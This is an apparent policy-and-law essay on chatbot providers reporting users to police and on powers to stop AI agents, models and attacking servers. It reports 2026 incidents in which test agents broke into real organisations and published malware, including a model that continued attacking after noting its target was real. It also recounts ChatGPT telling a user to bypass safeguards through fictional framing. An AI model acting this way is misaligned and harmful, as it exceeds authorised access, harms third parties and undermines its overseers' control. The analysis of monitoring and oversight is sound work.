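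One of them concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. Police accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because they may show whether a conversation was a story, an argument with the chatbot or a plan. The dates imply that police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter it was reporting on.

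The case also shows that a report can do much more harm than a police visit. In the earlier calculation, a visit was justified at a probability of about 0.1 per cent if a massacre was a thousand times as bad as the visit. If a referral instead puts a harmless man in custody for weeks, and his detention is fifty times as bad as a visit, the threshold rises to about 5 per cent. If the police also stop only one in ten real attackers, it rises to one in three. Many referrals presumably end with a conversation on a doorstep, but the provider cannot control which ones do.

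OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering July to December 2026. The first is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country. The company is also expanding the measures it takes without involving the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that since July parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. An alert involves someone who knows the teenager without creating a police record, although a parent may be the person in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

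### What the law permits and requires

The emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act allows providers to report a danger but does not require them to. It applies only if the provider believes in good faith that the danger requires disclosure without delay. That wording favours a narrow policy like OpenAI's, because a provider that suspects violence months away may struggle to explain why disclosure could not wait.

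It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI relied on it to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, and Corley found that the company had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT, but she did not rule out that it could. If the Act doesn't apply, its limits do not stop providers from reporting users on much weaker grounds, and those users would have to rely on the companies' privacy policies and any other laws that protect them.

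American law does require providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they actually know of it, whether or not harm is imminent. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. A similar duty for threats would require far more interpretation, though this precedent makes it look feasible. An abusive image is itself illegal, and software can recognise known copies, whereas a sentence about killing someone may be a plot, a joke or a line from a novel. Police already struggle with the volume of reports about images.

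Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may have happened already, be under way or be "likely to take place". The threat does not have to be imminent and the victim does not have to be identified, so a company could have to report users who would not meet OpenAI's standard for reporting.

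Its reach over chatbots is uncertain, because the Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot stores what the user types so that he can return to it, but it writes the replies itself, and most people use it for those replies, not for storage. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of its service, but that doesn't settle whether a private conversation with ChatGPT counts as hosted content.

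| Rule | Effect | What triggers it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's duty for therapists | Requires reasonable protection | A patient's serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police |
| US emergency exception | Permits disclosure | Good-faith belief that danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A government body |
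| US law on child abuse material | Requires a report | Actual knowledge of apparent material | NCMEC |
| Article 18 (EU) | Requires a report, if it covers chatbots | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime against life or safety | Police or judicial authorities |
| OpenAI's policy | The company's own rule | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

In June 2026 Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, its third attempt at a law on online harms, according to the law professor Michael Geist. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would establish crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). Such a protocol might mean calling the police or only showing the user a helpline number. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and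 Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but thought its effect would depend on details still to be settled. Sharma welcomed it but said it fell short of what her province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, had warned in February that a law requiring companies to report every suspicion was "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)).

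A provider can also face legal risk whether it reports a conversation or stays silent. 정 notes that South Korean law imposes no general duty on private platforms to report plans for violent crime, yet a company that volunteers a conversation to investigators may have to prove that it met the privacy law's exception for urgent threats to life. If it stays silent, victims may accuse it of negligence.

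### How a duty could backfire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. A provider can therefore scan conversations for its own purposes without a warrant. If a statute ordered the provider to scan, a court might treat it as an agent of the state, and defendants could ask judges to exclude any evidence the provider found.

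*United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a Tenth Circuit case, shows how such a problem can arise. AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email to known child abuse material, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. The court, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, and that the analyst had searched the email by opening more than AOL had examined. The ruling did not make AOL a state agent. Other federal courts have treated such scans as private because the companies chose to run them for business reasons, and a legal duty to scan would remove that basis for treating them as private.

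Under the reasoning in *Ackerman*, a duty to report what a provider has already found is much safer than a duty to search. Police could read the passages that a human reviewer had read, but would probably need a warrant for the rest of the account. This favours Lior's version, which applies only after a flag and a review. Adopting the whole *Tarasoff* rule would be riskier, because it also covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, and a provider could avoid liability for those only by searching for them. If a court excluded the evidence, prosecutors might be unable to convict the attacker, even if police had stopped the attack.

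A reporting duty might also make users less willing to confide in a chatbot. Some of them are in crisis and have nobody else to talk to. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a Stanford study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, credited it with helping them avoid suicide. The study relied on users' own accounts and did not examine police reports, so it shows what people might lose if they stopped confiding in a chatbot, but not how many would stop. A duty can deter only users who know about it, but the publicity around arrests like the one in Florida will make more of them aware of the risk.

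The people a duty to warn deters may not be the dangerous ones. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar that she could get around its safeguards by presenting attacks as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI says that when its updates frustrated her, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. A determined attacker can disguise his questions or run a model on his own computer, where no company monitors him. Those who remain visible include careless attackers, whom the police would want to find, and many people who are only venting.

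Liability could also fall most heavily on companies that monitor their users. OpenAI is in court partly because its system flagged the account and its staff reviewed it. A competitor that had never scanned anything would have left far less evidence of what it knew. 정 calls this a paradox, and Lior warns that too broad a duty would give companies a perverse incentive to stop monitoring. She expects courts to reject wilful blindness, now that companies know that some users turn violent. That is plausible for a provider that switches off a working monitoring system, but less certain for one that never built such a system or that advertises private conversations it cannot read.

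### A middle course

*Between 998 and 911*, a 2026 proposal from NYU's Center on Tech Policy, tries to avoid several of these problems by separating what a provider does itself from what it tells the government. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police. The provider would decide for itself how to respond to material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, for example by restricting the account. When a user seems to be in crisis, it might direct them to 988, the American suicide and crisis line.

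The law would mainly require AI chatbot providers covered by the rules to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violent conversations, with privacy protections. It would hold them accountable for carrying out the policy in good faith, but they would have no general duty to monitor users.

Not imposing a duty to monitor reduces the state-agent problem. Requiring companies to publish a policy would help reduce the secrecy that Cheon and colleagues found, provided the policy contained real criteria. Requiring every covered company to have a policy, and judging each on good faith, would also reduce the legal risk of careful review. But a company that barely monitors could still write a modest policy and follow it faithfully.

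The proposal would probably not have required a report about Van Rootselaar in June 2025. If OpenAI is right that there was no imminent planning, the provider could have decided whether to report her, as it could at the time. Its requirement that a threat be specific is stricter than OpenAI's present criteria, which allow for an unstated target. The Florida woman, who named a sheriff's office and wrote that she had a new gun, fits the test for referral much better. A legislature that wanted a report in both cases would have to drop the requirement of imminence, as Article 18 does, and accept that police would visit many more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

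## The view that AI agents and models may be stopped sooner than people

Some people argue that suspicious behaviour alone should be enough to stop an AI agent, even where it would not justify arresting a person. They point out that a mistaken report to the police can put an innocent person in custody, whereas mistakenly halting an agent interrupts a task that the operator can often restart within minutes.

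### The argument for a lower threshold

If interrupting a task loses an hour of work and a break-in takes a thousand hours to repair, then by the earlier calculation, halting the agent is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat passes about 0.1 per cent. On this view, the calculation can be applied unchanged because software, unlike a harmless person, has no claim against being stopped.

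People can halt an AI agent without proving criminal intent, which a prosecutor must prove in an attempt case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why intent matters less here. Anthropic instructed its models to break into fictional companies and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that hosted the tests, the models did have internet access, and they broke into real organisations. A human tester with the same instructions might have had a good defence to a criminal charge, but the organisations would still have needed the intrusion to end.

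Agents can also do damage before a judge could hear both sides. In one of those tests, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

### What a halt can cost

OpenAI already stops customers' agents on suspicion. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when the agent seems to be departing from the user's instructions. OpenAI warns that a flag is not proof of wrongdoing and that the system can flag legitimate work. Customers who use the API generally cannot resume a stopped conversation. The review lags behind the agent's actions, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo it.

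A halt can therefore leave work half done. For example, an agent moving a clinic's appointments to a new system might stop after deleting the old records but before writing the new ones. The clinic would have been better off if the agent had finished or never started. If the interruption loses a hundred hours instead of one, the threshold in the calculation rises from about 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent.

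Stopping an agent also affects its operator, who may have paid for the service, promised results to clients and built a business on it, much like the programmer who loses her account to a ban. The operator needs to know why the agent stopped, but OpenAI's alerts do not always give a reason, particularly where OpenAI has agreed not to store the customer's data. OpenAI advises developers to let a person review what the agent did.

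Given these drawbacks, the argument supports only a pause that someone reviews promptly and can lift. Suspicion is a weak basis for a stop that nobody can reverse, especially if the agent was hired to do work that looks like an attack, such as security testing.

### The incidents of 2026

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff there found the message about 36 hours later and confirmed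 the flaw on 15 September.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response (Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

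The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the early signs to late May, when an internal team saw agents in training reach the internet and leave messages for one another without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Within days, agents looking for the answers to one test entered Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

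Hugging Face detected the intruding agent and contained it on its own systems. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it had already told the police but did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. The next day it linked them to the Hugging Face breach. It later deactivated the internal model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

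The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next, the earliest from April. The worst involved a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack. In another incident, a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

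By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes one agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and another that paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had warned more than 100 organisations about such activity by 26 September. The true number of incidents is unknown. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a count by the independent evaluation group METR, relies mostly on what companies publish, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

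| Incident | Start | Who noticed first | Who could have stopped it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic or its testing partner | Up to about three months to discovery |
| Malicious package on PyPI (one of those three) | Not published | PyPI's automated security | PyPI, Anthropic or its partner | About an hour to removal |
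| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, or Services Australia by fixing the flaw | 84 days until the victim read the warning |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI | More than two months to discovery |
| Hugging Face | About 10 July, with warning signs from late May | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI everywhere; Hugging Face on its own servers | Days to containment; about nine days until OpenAI began stopping the runs |

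None of these delays came from a demanding standard of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves and could have stopped any of them on suspicion alone, but usually nobody was watching at the time. A lower standard would have made no difference to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not know about it for weeks. It might have mattered before the Hugging Face breach, because staff had seen suspicious behaviour in late May and the tests continued.

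Both companies have since focused on earlier monitoring. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs and blocked models from reaching the live internet during them. Anthropic added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### Who may stop an agent

The person or company that runs an agent, called its operator, can stop it for any reason or none. OpenAI did so in July when it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). The model's provider can also cut off access to it under the terms of service, which disables the agent wherever its tools are running. The provider cannot do this if the operator has downloaded an open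 model and runs it on their own hardware.

A host may stop a program on its own machines, subject to its contract with the customer. For example, PyPI's automated system removed the malicious package after recognising harmful code, without having to work out who had published it or why. The state can act through warrants and seizure orders, and courts have let police remove malware from private computers.

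The victim may do what it likes on its own systems. Hugging Face could block the agents, cancel stolen credentials and shut down its servers without asking anyone, but it had no authority outside its own network. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, or to damage one intentionally, and defines damage to include impairing the availability of a program. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair the operation of a program. Stopping an agent on somebody else's server fits both descriptions, and neither statute makes an exception for people under attack. When Congress authorised companies in 2015 to take defensive measures, it excluded measures that substantially harm another party's system without consent.

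Necessity might be a defence for someone who breaks the law to stop an AI system. Under the Model Penal Code, a person may break a law to avoid a greater harm, unless the legislature has ruled that choice out. Courts commonly also require that the danger was imminent and that no lawful alternative existed. Federal defendants face a further difficulty, because the Supreme Court in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that a statute does not provide.

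If Hugging Face had traced the agents to OpenAI's network and disabled them there, the defence would probably have failed, because Hugging Face was able to protect itself on its own servers and could have telephoned OpenAI. A hospital would have a much better argument if its machines were failing and the host did not answer its calls.

Rules on defence of property fit AI agents poorly. The Code's rule allows force against a person who is trespassing on land or taking movable goods, and an agent copying data does neither. The machine from which an agent attacks may also belong to a bystander. OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts on four other services, one of them as a relay, so a counterattack on the relay would have hit a company that had done nothing wrong. English law lets people damage property to protect their own when it needs immediate protection. But under the Criminal Damage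 Act 1971, changing a computer's contents counts as damage only if it impairs the machine physically, so the defence does not extend to computer misuse.

The civil law of private necessity offers a better model. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept its ship tied to a dock through a storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. A similar rule would let a victim disable an agent in an emergency and then compensate the host or operator if the agent was harmless. Having to pay for mistakes would give the victim a reason to check first. Courts do not appear to have applied the rule to AI agents, and it would not by itself remove criminal liability.

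### Identification and emergency contacts

A victim who can reach an AI agent's operator seldom needs to break into a system to stop the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that agents carry identifiers and that operators monitor them in real time and keep logs. A website might be able to use an identifier to find out which system it is dealing with and whom to contact if something goes wrong. It could then ask the operator to pause the agent, rather than having to either tolerate the agent or attack it.

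Identifiers work best for agents that follow the rules. The agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so an identity check might well have pointed to an innocent account holder. An agent can less easily pass as someone else in its provider's own records. If a victim can give the time of an intrusion and the addresses involved, the provider can search its logs for an agent that was active there. OpenAI took until 20 July to make the connection, four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. From 13 to 19 July its agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own internal network, so making the connection sooner would have helped OpenAI too.

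That kind of search requires a contact at each major provider and host who answers at any hour. Many websites already publish an address for reports of security flaws, but an inbox can be too slow. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email arrived before 3 a.m. on a Thursday, and Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. An emergency line would need a way to confirm the caller's identity, because a competitor or criminal could otherwise use it to shut down someone else's agents. When a verified caller makes a request, the operator should at least pause the agents briefly while it investigates.

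### Blocking a whole model

Stopping a model is a much more drastic measure than stopping one agent, because it also stops every agent and product that runs on the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't need a court's permission first, but the provider can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

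*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was looking into test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it never meant to test anything on Hugging Face, and the Commission could answer that the agents still ended up on real servers.

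The power to withdraw a model from the market would also have helped little in July, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved, but its agents played a smaller part.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

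The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model's sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and only if these happened outside structured testing. The companies would apparently not have had to report the Hugging Face or Anthropic incidents, since both arose in tests. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the transparency laws already in force in the United States.

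| | EU AI Act | Draft published by Politico | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | A court, at the government's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Role of the courts | Review afterwards | Approval beforehand | Not specified in published summaries |
| Status | In force | Unpublished by its sponsors; leaked | Introduced in the House |

The draft gives a model more protection than some people get. Britain's Home Secretary can impose a terrorism prevention and investigation measure (TPIM) on a person based on a reasonable belief, while under the draft an American official would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to stop a model. The standards differ because a needless shutdown would hurt the many people who rely on a popular model and have done nothing suspicious, and because a government could use the power against a company it disliked. A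 judge is a sensible check on an order that would last for months.

An imminence test is less suitable for the first few hours. Proof of imminence may arrive too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the evidence will often be in the developer's own logs. A legislature could let an official suspend a model for a day or two on good evidence of serious danger, and require a court's approval for anything longer. There is even less reason to wait when only the developer uses an unreleased model, because the developer loses some research time but no customer's work is interrupted.

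## Disabling servers and networks before an attack

AI providers can stop agents that run on their own models, but they don't control the hacked home routers, rented servers and stolen accounts that attackers also use. Stopping these attackers may mean disabling that infrastructure. Police can get a warrant to alter infected machines, a company can sue for control of the attackers' web addresses, and some governments can have their officers hack into foreign servers without going to court. These options differ most in whether someone must already have done harm before they can be used.

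### Warrants to alter infected machines

An American magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only in her own district, which is of little use against a botnet, a network of infected machines that a hacker controls remotely. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to let investigators remotely enter computers inside or outside her district if hackers have damaged the machines without authorisation and the machines are in at least five districts. Planting malware counts as damage because it impairs a machine's integrity. The FBI must therefore show probable cause that a break-in has already happened, but it does not have to prove what the intruders would do next.

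In early 2021 hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state exploited unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. They left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return and control the server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March and many owners cleaned their machines, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. In the affidavit included in the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent told the judge that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells, which were hard to find. The FBI had the passwords, so it could copy each web shell as evidence and then make it delete itself. It had tested the deletion command on its own server without affecting other files, and had briefed an outside expert.

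The FBI did not tell the owners beforehand. It asked to delay notice for up to 30 days because the hackers might alter the web shells if they learned of the operation, but the government announced it on 13 April, four days after the warrant period began. The FBI then emailed the owners or their internet providers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malware. An intruder could therefore remain in a network after the FBI had removed the web shell.

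The operation against Volt Typhoon, another group that American officials tie to the Chinese state, was more preventive. Microsoft had judged that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The group hid its location by working through the KV Botnet, a network of hundreds of infected home and small-office routers, mostly too old to receive security updates. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which a judge accepted on 6 December 2023, describes a plan to find the routers by sending the botnet's own commands, which only infected machines could answer, and then to delete the malware and change settings to hinder reinfection.

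The FBI had tested the procedure on every type of router involved. Owners could undo the new settings by restarting the device, but the US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that a restart alone would leave it open to reinfection. The department reported no effect on the routers' legitimate functions, which is credible given the testing but is the government's account of its own operation. The FBI asked to delay notice for up to 60 days, and the government made the operation public on 31 January 2024.

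None of the router owners was a suspect. The FBI argued that this made no difference and cited *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that police with a warrant may search an innocent person's premises for evidence of someone else's crime. The argument is sound on this point, since a warrant depends on a link between the property and a crime. The router owners also benefited, unlike most people whose offices the police search.

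The FBI did not have to prove that Volt Typhoon was about to attack anything, because a past crime against the router owners justified the operation. Its main value, though, was to prevent later crimes against others. The same rule would not cover a server that a hacker had rented to prepare an attack, because nobody has damaged it.

### Suits to seize domains

Companies cannot get warrants, but they can sue. In December 2024, in federal court in Virginia, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a network it calls Storm-2139. Members collected customers' login credentials exposed on public websites, used them to get into AI services, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden material. Microsoft alleged in its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) that they had made thousands of harmful images with its Azure OpenAI Service, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft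 sued under laws against computer fraud, racketeering and trespass, among others.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft could do this even though the defendants it later named appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, because the companies that manage all .org and .net addresses are based in Virginia and can redirect a domain regardless of where its owner lives.

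Judges in these cases first hear only the plaintiff. In an earlier Microsoft suit over look-alike web addresses, Judge Rossie Alston Jr. found "good cause to believe" that the defendants had broken the law and were likely to do so again. He also found that immediate and irreparable harm would follow without an order, and that justice required acting before the defendants knew (JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021)). In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft had already cancelled the stolen credentials, but it argued from the defendants' past conduct that they would probably resume once they had new ones.

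The procedure can move quickly. Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Amadey and StealC, two kinds of malware that shared infrastructure, filing under seal on 10 June 2026. It got a restraining order the next day. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the public notice to the defendants, is dated 24 June and gave them 21 days to answer the suit. The court granted a preliminary injunction on 7 July. The defendants had no chance to object before the restraining order, although the court could still have reversed it.

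Microsoft's most preemptive seizure targeted Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers. Its software calculated new web addresses where it would look for orders. Microsoft worked out the calculation, predicted over six million future addresses, and blocked them in March 2020, according to its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. The addresses were not yet useful to the criminals, and blocking them did almost no harm to innocent people.

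In 2014, Microsoft got a court order transferring 23 domains from No-IP, a company whose customers use its addresses to reach their own computers. Criminals had been using some of these addresses to control two botnets. Neither No-IP nor its customers were warned. By No-IP's count, nearly five million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers went offline, though Microsoft had objected to only a small fraction of them. Microsoft began returning the domains two days later, and the last users were back online after nearly a week (Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved. The digital rights group EFF agreed that the internet was better off without the botnets but called Microsoft's legal theory dangerous.

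Microsoft was right about the botnets, but the judge had not heard from anyone who could explain how many other people depended on the same domains. A phone call to No-IP might have provided that information.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law that lets the state disable an attacking server before any damage occurs. One reason was that ordinary police powers don't extend abroad. In 2024, 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed came from foreign addresses, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). But an address shows only the last machine the traffic came through, which may be someone's hacked router.

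Under the law, the government collects communications data to find such servers. KDDI Research's *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向* (2026) distinguishes data that the government gets by agreement from data it takes without one. Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law* reports that officials may examine the IP addresses in traffic that crosses the border, but not domestic messages or the contents of any message. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports that communications within Japan are included. The statute's categories are traffic entering, leaving or passing through the country, which supports Digital Watch's account. Critics still say the law breaches the constitution's guarantee of secret communications, and Japan Press Weekly's *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) objects that the scheme puts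 everyone under surveillance.

Japanese law allows police officers to access and neutralise a server, for example by deleting the harmful program on it, once they detect signs of an impending serious attack. The same provision allows members of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to do so in certain cases. The National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025) describes the typical case as a campaign, in which one actor repeatedly attacks particular organisations or sectors using particular methods and infrastructure. Signs of a campaign are enough for the council, a body of senior ministers, to consider a response plan. The guideline provides for action against servers abroad as well as in Japan, but the police must consult the foreign minister before acting against those abroad.

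Japan's powers apply only when a rapid response is needed to prevent or limit a serious incident, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*, and they extend to the relay servers that attackers route their traffic through. An independent commission has to approve each operation beforehand, but if there is no time, officers can act first and report to it afterwards. The exception is understandable, but impending attacks will often leave no time, so prior approval could become rare.

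The power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026, the same day that designated infrastructure operators had to start reporting certain incidents. The powers over communications data do not start until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). For almost 14 months, officers may therefore disable servers without the law's main tool for identifying them. They will have to rely on information from victims, security companies and foreign governments, which makes a mistake more likely.

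A senior official told TV Asahi that the power was comparable to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026). After more attacks on Japan in October, the government repeated its intention to disable attacking computers (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026). In November it added an emergency package that includes AI and "cyber rescue teams" (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). The government does not appear to have announced that it has disabled any computers, so outsiders cannot yet tell how strictly the commission applies the test.

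### Persistent engagement and private strike-back

The United States gives its military more freedom than Japan gives its officers. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a policy of persistent engagement, on the theory that rival states attack constantly at a level too low to count as war and that waiting for a serious attack would leave the initiative with them. American operators work inside foreign networks all the time, watching opponents and disrupting their operations at the source. Japanese officers need signs of a particular attack before they enter a server, whereas American operators may already be there when the signs appear. The Americans need approval within the executive branch but not from a judge, and the public rarely learns what evidence they had.

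Trickbot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, was a target of both American approaches in 2020. Microsoft got a court order against it in October, and news reports said that Cyber Command had separately disrupted it in the weeks before the presidential election. Microsoft credits its own action with preventing a potential ransomware attack on voting systems. Nobody can verify that, since no such attack took place. The court papers record what Microsoft alleged, but no comparable public record exists for the military operation.

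| Route | Who approves | What they must find | Must harm have begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 41 warrant | Magistrate judge | Probable cause that hackers damaged the machines | Yes, the break-in |
| Domain suit | Federal judge, at first hearing only the plaintiff | Likely violations, likely repetition, irreparable harm | Usually |
| Japan's law | Independent commission, afterwards if urgent | Signs of a serious attack and an urgent need to act | No |
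| Persistent engagement | Executive branch | No published standard for each operation | No |

Some members of Congress want to let companies strike back as well, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act now forbids. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed data on other people's machines. The bill never passed, and it would not have allowed full preemption, since it protected only companies already under attack.

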